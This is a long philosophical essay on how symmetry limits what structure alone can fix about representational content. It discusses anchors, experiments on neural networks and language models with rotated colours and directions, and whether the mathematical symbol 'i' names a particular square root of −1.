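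Finding the smallest set of anchors can be hard in a large domain. *Base sizes for primitive groups with soluble stabilisers* (2020) cites a proof that deciding whether a given number of anchors is enough is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Finding some set that works is much easier, because one can keep anchoring elements that the remaining symmetries still move until there are none left.

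Anchors don't need different names. Albertson and Boutin discuss Frank Rubin's puzzle about a blind man who wants to tell the keys on a ring apart by the shapes of their handles. He needs three shapes for three to five keys, but only two for six or more. With six keys, he can give round handles to the first, second and fourth, and square handles to the rest. The gaps between the round handles are one, two and three steps, so no rotation or reflection preserves the pattern. A sensor that detects only whether a place is wet could anchor a map in the same way, if the wet places form an irregular pattern.

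### Causes, labels and actions

An anchor can be a cause, a label or a use in action. For example, a rat's presence at a spot makes a place cell fire, a language model's pattern for Tuesday is connected to the word "Tuesday", and a robot's unit for left turns the robot left. Each anchor adds a relation between the system and the domain, joining them in a larger structure. The anchor works if no symmetry of that larger structure moves the target while leaving the vehicle in place.

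A label is useful only if its own meaning is fixed. The researchers who labelled a network's inputs learned what "5" means from people who counted objects with them and corrected their mistakes. The label's meaning therefore depends on causes and actions outside the network.

Using a state to guide action may fix its content only if there is a history of such use. In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, lightning accidentally creates an exact duplicate of a person. According to Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but could acquire it once he had interacted with his surroundings and learned from successes and failures. On this view, a connection to the wheels or the muscles isn't enough to anchor a state the first time it is used.

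None of these anchors singles out left in a perfectly mirror-symmetric universe. Let s be the reflection of the whole universe. If a flash x causes a state v, the reflected flash s(x) causes the reflected state s(v), because the reflection preserves causal relations. It also preserves the relation between x and v if x is a place that v steers towards, or a word that people use for v.

Suppose the system is itself symmetric and v is its own mirror image, so s(v) = v. Then v has exactly the same relation to s(x) as to x, and any cause, label or action that connects v to one of them also connects it to the other.

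Cutter's woman on Earth is different because she and her twin are separate people, so her state is causally connected to her own flash and not to her twin's. But any description of this connection is equally true of her twin, whose flash is on the other side. Adding more causes, labels and actions wouldn't help, because each would have its own mirror image.

### Identifying digits from relations alone

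A symmetry that exists only in the part being examined should disappear when researchers examine more of the structure. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

Lässig measures ambiguity by how much uncertainty about the content remains for someone who knows the representation. If n candidates are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits. On the unordered line, it would be one bit for a vehicle at either end and zero for the one in the middle. For a nonzero number mod 7, it would be about 2.6 bits.

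Each of Lässig's networks had ten output units, one for each digit, and each unit received 50 connections. The similarity between two units is the cosine of the angle between their lists of connection strengths, so the ten units produce a table of 100 similarities. Lässig shuffled the units and asked whether this table was enough to tell which unit stood for which digit.

Each of the three groups had 1,000 networks. One group was untrained, one was trained normally, and one was trained with dropout, which here switched off a random 20% of the hidden units at each step. The two trained groups recognised digits almost equally well.

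For the main test, Lässig averaged the similarity tables of five networks whose output units had known labels. For each of ten other networks, Lässig then tried all 3,628,800 orders of the output units by computer and chose the one that brought the network's table closest to the average. Lässig also trained a separate network to identify a unit from a network's table, using 800 networks for training and 200 for testing.

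| Training | Units identified by the best match | Units identified by the trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Ordinary | 38% | 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% |

The decoder did much worse when it could use only the target unit's similarities to the other nine, and not the similarities among those nine. With only two units from the dropout networks, the best match was right 50% of the time, which is chance. It could do no better, because two units have only one similarity between them, and it is the same whichever unit comes first. As Lässig added units, accuracy rose steadily relative to chance, reaching ten times chance with all ten.

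The similarities among digits therefore seem uneven enough to make the structure rigid, and training with dropout makes them consistent across networks. The perfect score comes from only ten test networks, but they contain 100 units in total, so luck can't explain it.

However, the labels come from the five reference networks. If someone had swapped the labels "3" and "8" in all five, the method would have identified every 3 in the test networks as an 8. The experiment shows that structure can be used to transfer labels between networks without error, but not that structure alone makes a unit represent 3.

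Lässig replies that the method finds structure already in the networks instead of imposing an arbitrary code on them. This is true of the matching between networks, which doesn't depend on what anyone calls the digits. But a structural theory of content needs a match between the units and the digits. A more direct test would compare the table with similarities measured from the images, without a labelled network.

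Lässig also acknowledges that the measurements assume some context, such as knowing that a network classifies digits. A decoder could largely supply that context. Using the similarities, it correctly identified 99.8% of the time whether a dropout network had learned digits or pictures of clothing. But that decoder had also learned from labelled examples.

In a second experiment, a decoder estimated how far each input pixel was from the centre of the picture. It explained 84% of the variation in distance for networks with ordinary training and 70% for those trained with dropout. Even a perfect score would not show that structure distinguishes left from right, because a pixel and its mirror image are equally far from the centre.

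A match between much larger models raises the same question about labels. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", large models develop similar internal structures because they all increasingly approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren object that similar structure doesn't determine what either model represents. If one model's state responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light, finding a similar state in another model doesn't show whether the response to horses is an error. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches and found that many of the reported similarities disappeared when they corrected for this.

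### When the right match barely wins

In the networks without dropout, the right order of the units often fitted only slightly better than many wrong ones, so small differences between networks could make a wrong order fit best. The structure was nearly symmetric, meaning some rearrangements of the units almost preserved it.

A small example shows how sensitive the best match can be. Suppose A and B are 1.00 apart, B and C are 1.01 apart, and the distances among the vehicles are as follows.

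| | x to y | y to z | Misfit if x is A | Misfit if x is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.004 | 1.006 | 0.000032 | 0.000072 |
| After retraining | 1.006 | 1.004 | 0.000072 | 0.000032 |

The misfit is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding distances. Before retraining, the best match maps x to A. Changing each distance by 0.002 is enough to map x to C instead.

A researcher could deal with this by measuring more precisely or averaging over many networks. A theory on which the best match determines content has a harder problem, because it implies that retraining reversed what x and z represent, even if the system still activates x at A and uses it to get there. Requiring the best match to beat the alternative by a minimum margin would avoid such reversals, but any particular margin seems arbitrary, and content in nearly symmetric domains would often be indeterminate.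 The theory could instead say that x represents A only to some degree, but then a system that reliably goes to A would have states that barely represent it.

Anchors avoid the problem because they don't depend on the margin. If x is active only when the system is at A, that stays true when the distances change slightly. For nearly symmetric domains, an anchor seems to explain content much better than a very small numerical difference does.

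### Rotated colours and directions

Someone lost in the woods who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. If a guide pointed east and called it north, the same reasoning would lead that person to take west for south. The relations among the directions are the same in both cases, so only the guide's pointing determines how the directions map onto the woods.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, used this idea to test OpenAI's GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models, which had learned only from text. They represented directions with grids of 0s containing a single 1. For example, a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". For colours, they paired each of 367 names with its amounts of red, green and blue. The prompt contained examples of some words, such as "north", "east" and "northeast", and the model had to supply others, such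 as "south" and "west".

The researchers repeated the test in altered worlds. They rotated the compass directions by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, rotated the colours about an axis in colour space, and swapped pairs such as "left" and "right". They also tried assigning the words at random, which destroyed the relations among them. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right for words that had no examples in the prompt.

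| | Usual world | Rotated or swapped | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the altered worlds as in the usual one, so it wasn't simply repeating facts about directions and colours from its training text. The examples in the prompt served as anchors, and the relations GPT-3 had learned from text helped it fill in the rest. For compass directions, two suitable anchors are enough in principle. Anchoring "north" alone also fixes "south" but doesn't settle which side is east.

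The scores were low even with generous scoring, which accepted "red" as a correct answer for "deep tuscan red". The smaller models scored close to random guessing on directions. The colour result also doesn't show that human colour perception has a rotational symmetry, because the rotation preserved distances between the colours' red, green and blue values, which differ from the similarities people see.

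Since GPT-3, researchers have asked models to do more than fill in missing words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) takes the colour results to suggest that models may learn a structure very close to that of the red, green and blue values. But that match alone would fit the original and the rotated colours equally well. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked models to work out the coordinates of objects from compass directions after swapping, rotating or scrambling the axes. The models did worse than with the usual convention, so they hadn't fully separated the relations among directions from their ordinary meanings.

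*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) uses problems in which "north" and the other direction words have rotated meanings, but the prompt doesn't mention the rotation. The prompt gives the coordinates of one object and a chain of up to six directions leading to another. The coordinates fix the first object's position but not which way north points, because any rotation about that object leaves it in place. If the object is at (2, 3), two steps north could lead to (2, 5) or (4, 3), depending on the convention. A model can learn the rotated convention only from training.

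A model that correctly reports a relation may still fail to apply a symmetry to it. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), the smallest of three Qwen3.5 models correctly reported how two objects were arranged in 35 of 47 scenes, but correctly worked out the arrangement after a reflection in only 12. The two larger models were also much better at reporting arrangements than at reflecting them. Stating the original arrangement in the prompt affected the larger models but didn't help the smallest.

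### Does using a match choose between mirror images?

Having a structure and using it are therefore different abilities, and Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that only use can give a structure content. Williams builds on the requirement in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that a system must rely on a match, and divides it into two conditions:

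- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing responds to the relation among the vehicles.
- **Success relevance:** the system succeeds at its task partly because that relation matches a relation in the target.

Slight differences in colour among neurons might match something in the world, but the brain doesn't respond to those differences, so the first condition fails. Distances among states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the brain responded to the distances among its states, the second condition would fail, because the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies.

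Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first condition. Merullo and colleagues found that certain models turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to their internal state. Adding the same list to the state for "China" tended to produce "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams tentatively suggests that such models may respond to the offset between a country and its capital.

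The second condition is harder to test for text-only models, which might rely on a match with the world or only on a match with patterns in how people write. Williams proposes altering a model's states to fit one structure better than the other, then the reverse, and checking which change improves its performance more. This is possible if the two structures differ, as they do if people mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

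What counts as better performance depends on training. A model trained only to predict the next word succeeds by giving probable answers, even false ones. Further training on human ratings can make giving true answers part of the task. Williams concludes that text-only models could in principle represent the world, but that nobody has yet done the experiments needed to show they do.

Like the requirement of use, the comparison can't separate two mirror-image matchings. Any change to the distances between the vehicles improves or worsens the fit of both matchings by the same amount.

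Fit isn't a safe guide anyway. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) studied how vision networks' internal states change when an object's hue rotates. A random operation on those states could score higher on a geometric measure of fit than an operation fitted to the true change, yet completely destroy the network's later processing.

Success at a task can still distinguish between mirror-image matchings if the task is asymmetric. For example, a robot might work in a corridor with rooms A, B and C, and have internal states x, y and z that are related as the rooms are. If its task is only to get from one end to the other, it has to pass through the middle room, and both matchings explain its success equally well. If its task is to deliver parcels to A, and it arrives there whenever x is its goal, only the matching that sends x to A explains the deliveries. But the difference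 comes from the connection between x and A through the robot's sensors and wheels. Williams's second condition selects a matching here because it includes this connection, which is an anchor.

A text-only language model has no sensors or wheels, but its training connects its states to words. The words "left" and "right" also appear in different contexts, since most people are right-handed and have their hearts on the left. But these facts relate the two sides to human bodies, and people on Cutter's Mirror Earth would write the same sentences. A model trained there could receive the same words and human ratings and end up with the same numbers inside it, so both models would use the same structure in the same way.

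If the models' states for "left" nevertheless represent opposite sides, the difference must come from the people who wrote the text and rated the answers. Williams's account allows for this, because it uses a model's training history to determine what counts as success. Raters on Earth and Mirror Earth reward answers that are true of the side they call "left", which is a different side on each planet. If a model had only learned to predict the next word, its task would not connect it to either side, since a correct prediction on one planet would be equally correct on the other.

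## How can mathematicians refer to i rather than −i?

People can't point to or touch a number as they can their left hands, so causes and actions can't directly anchor a number's name the way they can anchor the word "left". This doesn't matter for most familiar numbers, because arithmetic singles them out. For example, 2 is 1 + 1. The number i is harder to single out, because arithmetic can't distinguish it from its mirror image, −i.

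No real number has a negative square, so mathematicians extend the real numbers by adding a number i whose square is −1. The resulting numbers, called complex numbers, have the form a + bi, where a and b are real. But −i has the same square as i, because (−i)² = (−1)² × i² = −1. So there are two square roots of −1, and it isn't obvious how the name "i" came to refer to one of them rather than the other.

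### An automorphism that swaps them

Complex conjugation sends a + bi to a − bi. It swaps i with −i and leaves every real number where it is. It clearly preserves sums. For products, we can multiply out both sides, replacing i² with −1:

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

(a − bi)(c − di) = (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i

The second result is the conjugate of the first, so conjugation preserves products too and is an automorphism. The identity is the only other automorphism that fixes every real number, because any such automorphism must send i to a number whose square is −1.

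Both i and −i satisfy the equation x³ + 2x² + x + 2 = 0. Substituting i for x gives −i − 2 + i + 2, which is 0, and substituting −i gives the conjugate of that sum, i − 2 − i + 2, which is also 0. Because the conjugate of 0 is 0, i satisfies any polynomial equation with real coefficients exactly when −i does. Longer descriptions don't distinguish i from −i either, because the two are in the same orbit. The equation ix = −1 is true of i and false of −i, but it already contains the name "i".

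People distinguish √2 from −√2 by saying that √2 is positive, but they can't distinguish i from −i this way. *Structuralism and the identity of indiscernibles* (Ketland, 2006) shows that algebra can't define an order on the complex numbers, since conjugation would turn −i < i into i < −i. The "imaginary part" function, which gives 1 for i and −1 for −i, has also been suggested, but nobody can define it without first choosing one of the roots, according to the blog The Universe of Discourse.

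The ambiguity is wider if the real numbers don't have to stay fixed. According to nLab's *complex number*, the complex numbers have infinitely many automorphisms that preserve addition and multiplication. Some of these swap √2 with −√2. In the real numbers, √2 is a square and −√2 isn't, but this doesn't distinguish them in the complex numbers, where every number is a square.

### Frege's test for a name

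The logician Gottlob Frege held that anyone who uses a phrase like "the largest proper fraction" as a name must first show that exactly one such thing exists. That phrase fails the test because there is no largest proper fraction, and "the square root of −1" fails it because −1 has two square roots.

Frege hoped to show that arithmetic, including the complex numbers, was part of logic. Brandom, in *The Significance of Complex Numbers for Frege's Philosophy of Mathematics*, argues that the symmetry between i and −i makes this impossible by Frege's own standards. A mathematician asked which square root of −1 is i will say it doesn't matter and we should just pick one. Brandom agrees that this is fine for mathematics, but asks how anyone can pick one if nothing distinguishes them.

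Geometry can distinguish i from −i only with a convention for drawing them. Mathematicians usually draw the real numbers along a horizontal line and put i above zero, so that multiplying by i turns the plane a quarter-turn anticlockwise. If they drew i below zero, multiplying by i would turn the plane clockwise. To say which direction is which, someone has to point to a clock or something similar, as in the problem of explaining "left" to a distant correspondent.

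Choosing a direction in one's imagination wouldn't help, because two people could never find out whether they had chosen the same one. Brandom compares this with Frege's example of two beings, one of whom sees as a point whatever the other sees as a plane. They agree on every theorem of projective geometry, because the theorems stay true when you swap "point" and "plane". Frege concluded that "point" has an objective meaning for both beings only if that meaning leaves out what each pictures. By the same standard, the objective meaning of "i" would leave out which root a person has in mind.

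### Building the numbers from pairs

Textbooks often define complex numbers as ordered pairs of real numbers. The pair (a, b) stands for a + bi, and the rule for multiplication is

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc).

If complex numbers are defined as ordered pairs of real numbers, i is (0, 1) and −i is (0, −1). These pairs are different because 1 and −1 are different real numbers, which have different arithmetic properties.

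However, the choice of (0, 1) for i is a convention. Another textbook could let (a, b) stand for a − bi and keep the same rule for multiplication, and i would then be (0, −1). The pairs give the two roots different descriptions, but they don't determine which description belongs to the number people already called "i".

*Logical aspects of quantum (non-)individuality* (2008) makes the more general point that, in standard set theory, every structure is part of some larger rigid structure, so i and −i are indiscernible only relative to a particular structure. The simplest way to make the complex numbers rigid, given the real numbers, is to mark one square root of −1. *Compatibility of representations of quantum systems* does this and concludes that i is a specific number only in the weak sense of being the marked one. The mark is an anchor, but marking the other root would give a structure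 of the same form, because conjugation turns one structure into the other.

### Numbers as places in a structure

The symmetry causes a different problem for structuralism about mathematics, the view that mathematics studies structures and that numbers are just places in them. The view is appealing partly because of an argument by Paul Benacerraf. If we build the whole numbers out of sets, starting with the empty set for 0, each new number can be either the set of all earlier numbers or the set containing only the previous number. The first method makes 2 a member of 4 and the second doesn't, but arithmetic works equally well either way. It seems silly to ask which method is right, so perhaps numbers aren't sets at all.

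In *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, Shapiro defends a version of structuralism on which structures exist whether or not anything has them. On this view, there is nothing more to a number than its relations to other numbers in its structure.

John Burgess and Jukka Keränen objected that Shapiro's structuralism seems to make i and −i the same number. If a place is nothing more than its role in the structure, two places with the same role must be one place. But if i = −i, then 2i = 0, so i = 0 and its square is 0 instead of −1. The same reasoning would reduce Euclidean space to a single point, because sliding the whole space can carry any point to any other. *Chasing Individuation* gives Keränen's simpler example of the integers with addition alone, where 1 and −1 would be the same. Wigglesworth (2018) notes that the problem also threatens several other versions of structuralism.

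Burgess and Keränen ask what makes i and −i two numbers, while Brandom asks how a name can refer to one of them rather than the other. Ketland treats these as separate puzzles, and an answer to the first may not help with the second.

### What makes them two?

James Ladyman replied to Burgess and Keränen that i and −i are weakly discernible, like Black's two spheres. Each is the negative of the other but not of itself, since i + (−i) = 0 while i + i = 2i. A structuralist can therefore count any two weakly discernible places as different.

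Ketland objects that this presupposes identity, because to say that y is the negative of x is to say that x + y *equals* 0. Some philosophers make the same objection about the spheres. Ladyman's test also fails for some other structures. Ketland describes one with two positions in which the only definable relation that nothing bears to itself is the empty relation, so the test would count the two positions as one. It would also count three bare points with no relations as one.

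Even where the test works, it doesn't explain how to name i, because "the one that is the other's negative" describes both roots.

Shapiro rejects the demand for a relation that makes i and −i distinct. Hannes Leitgeb and Ladyman defended a similar position in 2008. On this view, it is a basic fact about the complex numbers that −1 has two square roots. Ketland is sympathetic, because mathematicians ordinarily take identity for granted. For example, they call a relation a function if, whenever it takes x to both y and z, y = z.

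*Criteria of identity and the hermeneutic goal of ante rem structuralism* (Normand, 2018) criticises this appeal to mathematical practice. Shapiro's structuralism adds the philosophical claim that numbers are places in universals, general patterns that many things can share. Normand thinks the identity problem challenges that claim, not mathematics.

This limit on what practice can show is fair, because mathematicians can prove that −1 has two square roots without having any view about universals. But Burgess and Keränen's argument assumes that places with the same role are identical, and a structuralist who takes identity as basic can reject that assumption. The structuralist can therefore avoid the absurd conclusion that i = −i, even if this reply doesn't give an independent reason to believe in places.

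*What i and -i could not be* suggests that we could avoid such places by reading "i ≠ −i" as a general statement about every system with the structure of the complex numbers, rather than about two particular objects. We would then not need to explain what distinguishes the two objects, but "i" would not be an ordinary name.

### Is "i" a name at all?

Shapiro proposes that "i" works like the "n" in a proof that begins "Let n be an even number". In that proof, n = 2k for some whole number k, so n² = 4k², which is divisible by 4. The proof uses only what is true of all even numbers, so its conclusion holds for all of them, and "n" doesn't have to name a particular one. Logicians call such a letter a parameter. In the same way, mathematicians can show that −1 has a square root and then say "Let i be a square root of −1".

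*An i for an i* supports the proposal with work in linguistics on phrases that seem to pick out a single thing. For example, if a chess set comes with nine white pawns, its owner can say she never used the extra pawn, although nothing makes any particular pawn the extra one.

Brandom reaches a similar view by comparing two triangles. If a triangle's sides all have different lengths, someone who labels them A, B and C can explain which side A is by saying that it is the longest. No side of an equilateral triangle can be picked out this way, but the labels are still useful. Brandom calls labels like these "merely distinguishing" terms, which people may use as long as they never draw a conclusion that depends on which side is which.

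An ordinary parameter lasts only until the end of a proof, whereas mathematicians have used "i" for centuries. This difference doesn't seem important, because we can think of complex analysis as one long argument that begins by choosing a square root of −1.

Räz (2015) raises a more technical objection in *Say My Name*. A structure with four places and no relations has six operations that swap two places and leave the other two alone, one for each pair. But all six have the same structural description, so Räz argues that a structuralist who can't name the places can't count six of them. Richard Pettigrew and Shapiro have both discussed using parameters in such cases. If a, b, c and d stand for the places, swapping a with b is different from swapping a with c. Räz replies that this distinguishes only operations on letters unless each letter belongs to a definite place, which would amount to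 naming the places.

Räz's reply seems to require too much. "There are six swaps" contains none of the letters and is true however the letters match the places, so no particular matching has to be the right one.

Leng (2018) raises a more serious difficulty in *An 'i' for an i, a Truth for a Truth*. Shapiro wants to take mathematical sentences at face value, so that "i" is a name like "Paris". This was supposed to give structuralism an advantage over fictionalism, which treats mathematics as something like a useful story. If "i" is a parameter, structuralists can't take it at face value either, and they lose some of that advantage.

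### Could "i" name one root for no reason?

Breckenridge and Magidor, in *Arbitrary Reference*, keep the idea that "i" is a real name. They think that when someone says "Let Pierre be an arbitrary Frenchman", "Pierre" refers to one particular, ordinary Frenchman. Nobody can know which one, because nothing settles it except the fact that "Pierre" refers to him. On their view, "i" likewise refers to one of the two square roots of −1, and nothing about people's words, intentions or surroundings determines which.

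Their main argument is that this makes good sense of everyday reasoning. If a set of numbers has a smallest member and a mathematician says "Let k be the smallest", k seems to name that number. It would be strange if letters worked completely differently whenever more than one thing fitted the description. In *Structuralist Neologicism*, Boccuni and Woods use arbitrary reference to explain mathematical terms more generally.

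Breckenridge and Magidor acknowledge that the most compelling objection comes from the view, held by most philosophers, that what a word refers to depends entirely on how people use it and on the world around them. If reference can be arbitrary, "Pierre" could refer to Jacques Chirac in one world and Nicolas Sarkozy in another, even if the two worlds were otherwise exactly alike. The theory could also allow two symmetric brain or network states to have definite contents that nothing else explains.

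They accept this consequence and compare not knowing who Pierre is to not knowing how a coin will land. If the toss is truly random, nothing in the present state of the world determines the result, so it isn't surprising that nobody knows it. They admit that people can look at the coin afterwards, whereas nobody can ever find out who Pierre is. The comparison explains why we wouldn't know who Pierre is if there were a fact about it, but it gives little reason to believe that there is one.

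In *A Counterexample to the Breckenridge-Magidor Account of Instantial Reasoning*, Haze attacks the argument from everyday reasoning by considering things that nobody ever refers to. Suppose such a thing exists, and someone says "Let O be one". If "O" referred to it, somebody would have referred to it, so "O" can't refer to it. Yet it seems possible to reason about such things using a letter. This weakens the case that letters in proofs always refer, which was the main reason to believe in arbitrary reference. The example doesn't directly concern i, since being a square root of −1 has nothing to do with whether anyone refers to it.

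A third option is Hartry Field's idea of partial reference. On this view, "i" refers partly to each root, and a sentence containing it is true if it is true whichever root we assign to "i". If we assign one root to "i", we must assign the other to "−i", because "i + (−i) = 0" would be false if both terms stood for the same root.

Partial reference doesn't require any hidden fact about which root is i, but it allows an "or" sentence to be true when neither of its parts is true, unlike an ordinary "or" sentence. Suppose someone could point to the two roots. "i is this one or that one" would be true because it holds on both assignments. Yet neither "i is this one" nor "i is that one" would be true, because each fails on one assignment.

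These three views all assume that −1 has two square roots and differ over how "i" relates to them, so none of them explains what makes i and −i two numbers. Arbitrary reference is the only one on which "i" refers to a single root, and it doesn't explain why "i" refers to that root rather than the other.

### Why the mathematics doesn't change

| View | What "i" refers to | Could two communities with identical textbooks mean opposite roots? |
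|---|---|---|
| Parameter | no root in particular | no, because neither means a particular root |
| Arbitrary reference | exactly one root | yes, and they could never find out |
| Partial reference | partly each root | no, because both refer partly to each |

These differences never affect a calculation. If everyone had always used "i" for the other root, the textbooks would contain the same sentences and proofs. Replacing i with −i throughout a theorem about the complex numbers gives another theorem. For instance, e^(ix) = cos x + i sin x becomes e^(−ix) = cos x − i sin x, which is also true for every real number x.

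The parameter view therefore seems to be the account of "i" that assumes the least. It explains why mathematicians can ignore the question of which root they mean, without adding a fact about reference that no proof uses. Its main drawback is that it gives up the idea that "i" is a name like any other, but the symmetry already gives some reason to do that.

Mathematicians do need to use "i" for the same root throughout a calculation. Since i × i = −1 but i × (−i) = 1, switching roots halfway through would give the wrong sign. An engineer who uses complex numbers to describe a turning wheel must also decide whether multiplying by i stands for a clockwise or an anticlockwise turn. Either choice gives the right predictions if everyone on the project sticks to it, and the engineer can explain the choice to a colleague by pointing to a clock.

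## Was there ever a fact about which one is represented?

No proof depends on which square root of −1 "i" refers to, so mathematicians can ignore the question or deny that it has an answer. Doing either is harder with the states of a brain or a network, because those states guide behaviour and can apparently be right or wrong.

Take the unordered line again, with ends A and C and with B between them. Suppose a system has states x, y and z that match the three points, and that x seems to represent A. There is a short argument that no fact makes this so:

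1. Nothing except structure helps to determine what x represents. (Structure here means the relations among the vehicles, the relations in the domain and the match between them.)
2. The domain has an automorphism that moves A. The reflection swaps A with C.
3. If nothing except structure helps to determine content, and an automorphism moves A to C, then nothing favours A over C.
4. So no fact makes x represent A rather than C.

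Premise 3 is the safest, because the reflected matching is as perfect as the original. A purely structural theory is therefore compatible with x representing both ends, neither end, or only what the ends have in common, but not with x representing A alone.

Premise 2 has to be checked for each domain. It is probably false of human colour and true of addition mod 7. Hilbert and Kalderon, who think every possible quality space is asymmetrical, would reject it for all qualities of experience. Liu (2024), in *Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia*, finds their claim too strong, because left and right form a symmetric quality space in humans. Liu also mentions a mantis shrimp that can detect every kind of polarisation of light. The possible polarisations form a ball, which looks the same from every direction. That symmetry belongs to the light, and the shrimp's own quality space could still be lopsided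 if one of the three kinds of unit its eyes use to detect polarisation is more sensitive than the others.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks. That no fact *makes* x represent A doesn't yet imply that x doesn't represent A. To get that far, the argument needs a further premise, that if x represents A rather than C, something makes it so. There are four main positions on what follows:

| Position | What x represents | What it rejects |
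|---|---|---|
| Determinate through something outside structure | A | premise 1 |
| Determinate for no reason | one particular end | the further premise |
| Indeterminate | A or C, with nothing to settle which | no premise |
| Always coarser | an end of the line | the first impression that x represented A |

### The case for each position

Most theories of content reject premise 1. They can explain why the system is wrong about where it is if light at A normally activates x, but fog one day makes x active at C. Structure still matters a great deal on these theories, since it allows one or two anchors to settle the content of a whole set of states. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, similarly argue that a structural match isn't enough, because the content of a space of neural activity depends on its computational context. If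 that context consists only of further relations inside the brain, it adds structure and may remove the symmetry, but if it includes the senses, it brings in something from outside the brain.

The second position treats the content of x as a brute fact, as the theory of arbitrary reference treats the reference of "i". Its main attraction is logical, because if x represents one end or the other, there is a particular end that it represents, just as a coin that has landed heads or tails has landed on a particular side.

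Nobody could ever find out which end it is. Morrison (2017), in *Perceptual Variation and Structuralism*, raises this difficulty with a lemon that looks pure yellow to Miriam and slightly greenish to Aaron, although both have normal colour vision. If only one of them sees its shade accurately, even complete evidence about the lemon, the light and both people's eyes wouldn't show which. We also can't find out how tall Socrates was when he died, but that is because his body has decomposed. Morrison compares the lemon case to absolute velocity. The earth moves at one speed relative to Mars and at another relative to the sun, and many physicists and philosophers reject a further, absolute speed because nobody could know it.

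This isn't a proof, since a fact could be unknowable. But it counts more heavily against brute content than against the idea that only Miriam or only Aaron is right. Their eyes differ, and a theory could at least appeal to that difference, whereas A is exactly as good a candidate as C for what x represents.

On the third position, x has two candidate contents and nothing determines which one it has, as with "i" on Field's account of partial reference. It is true that x and z represent opposite ends, but "x represents A" is neither true nor false.

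Morrison doubts that indeterminacy can explain the lemon case. If the word "centimetre" is slightly vague, it may be unclear whether a stick of about ten centimetres is over or under ten, but a slightly longer or shorter stick will clearly be one or the other. So anyone who says it is *always* indeterminate whose colour perception is accurate has to explain where so much indeterminacy comes from. A symmetry explains this because it leaves open every question that separates A from C, however the example is varied, without changing the fact that y represents B.

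The fourth position is that x never represented anything as specific as A. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum* (Schoettle 2009) supports a view of this kind with a thought experiment about a man called Perry. At eight every morning, aliens tamper with his visual system, and every colour seems to him to have changed to its opposite since the day before. This has gone on for so long that he has forgotten which colour the sky had first. He no longer uses the word "blue" and refers to colours only by descriptions such as "the colour of the sky yesterday".

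Perry's brain stores colours as the directions of small magnets, and the store's only output to the rest of the brain is whether a colour is the same as or different from an earlier one. Each morning the aliens turn the whole store 180 degrees, so the magnets for remembered colours point the opposite way, while new signals arrive as before. The store therefore registers today's sky as different from yesterday's but the same as the sky two days ago.

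The next morning the same thing happens, and Perry is again in the physical state he was in 24 hours earlier. Each day he correctly says that the sky looks different from yesterday, yet no description of his physical state could reveal which of the two colours he is seeing. Schoettle concludes that his states represent only sameness and difference, and that ours do too. Schoettle traces this view to the philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Rudolf Carnap. On this view, to judge that something is blue is just to class it with certain other things.

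The conclusion is convincing for Perry, but Schoettle designed him so that his colour store outputs only comparisons. Other people seem to do more than compare. Liu cites experiments from the 1950s in which people could distinguish about 150 pure spectral colours side by side, but could identify only about 15 when shown one at a time. For example, someone can see that two green lights of 550 and 554 nanometres differ, yet be unable to say later which one has come back on. Schoettle's view fits such neighbouring shades well, but it fits yellow and blue less well because most people recognise either one by itself.

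### Was the mirrored map wrong?

The last two positions can sound like the same view in different words. They disagree about what counts as an error.

Suppose the mirror-image town has two identical fountains, one on Elm Street in the west and one on Oak Street in the east. A machine prints a map on tracing paper from a list of distances that doesn't mention east or west. A visitor picks one of the two fountain dots and happens to lay the map face down, so that her dot falls on Oak Street. She follows the map and finds a fountain, and all her other trips succeed too.

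A week later she looks up and reads the sign for Oak Street. By then the tourist office has announced that her dot stands for the fountain on Elm Street. From now on, using the map face down would be a mistake. Had she been making that mistake all week?

If the dot was indeterminate between the two fountains, "I'm at the dot" was true on one reading and false on the other, so she was neither definitely right nor definitely wrong. If the dot had only the coarser content, it stood for a fountain at a certain distance from the avenue. Her claim was then true, and the tourist office later gave the dot a more specific content.

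| Where she says "I'm at the dot" | If the dot is indeterminate | If its content is coarser |
|---|---|---|
| The Oak Street fountain | neither true nor false | true |
| The Elm Street fountain | neither true nor false | true |
| A bakery | false | false |
| Oak Street on Monday, Elm Street on Tuesday | one of the two claims is false, but neither is definitely the false one | both true |

The last row assumes that the dot stands for the same fountain on both days. Whichever fountain that is, she was at the other fountain on one of the two days.

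On one of the other two positions, her use of the map is enough to settle which fountain the dot stands for, so it stood for the Oak Street fountain all week and she was right. On the other, the dot stood for one particular fountain for no reason, so she may have been wrong all week and could not have found out from the sign or the tourist office.

Which description fits a system depends partly on whether the system has to keep track of which side the target is on. If the visitor only wants a drink, either fountain will do, and it seems unreasonable to call a map that never misled her inaccurate. But if she left her umbrella at Monday's fountain, she fails if she goes to the other one on Tuesday. A defender of the coarser content can allow for this by adding a relation, so that on Tuesday the dot means "the same fountain as yesterday".

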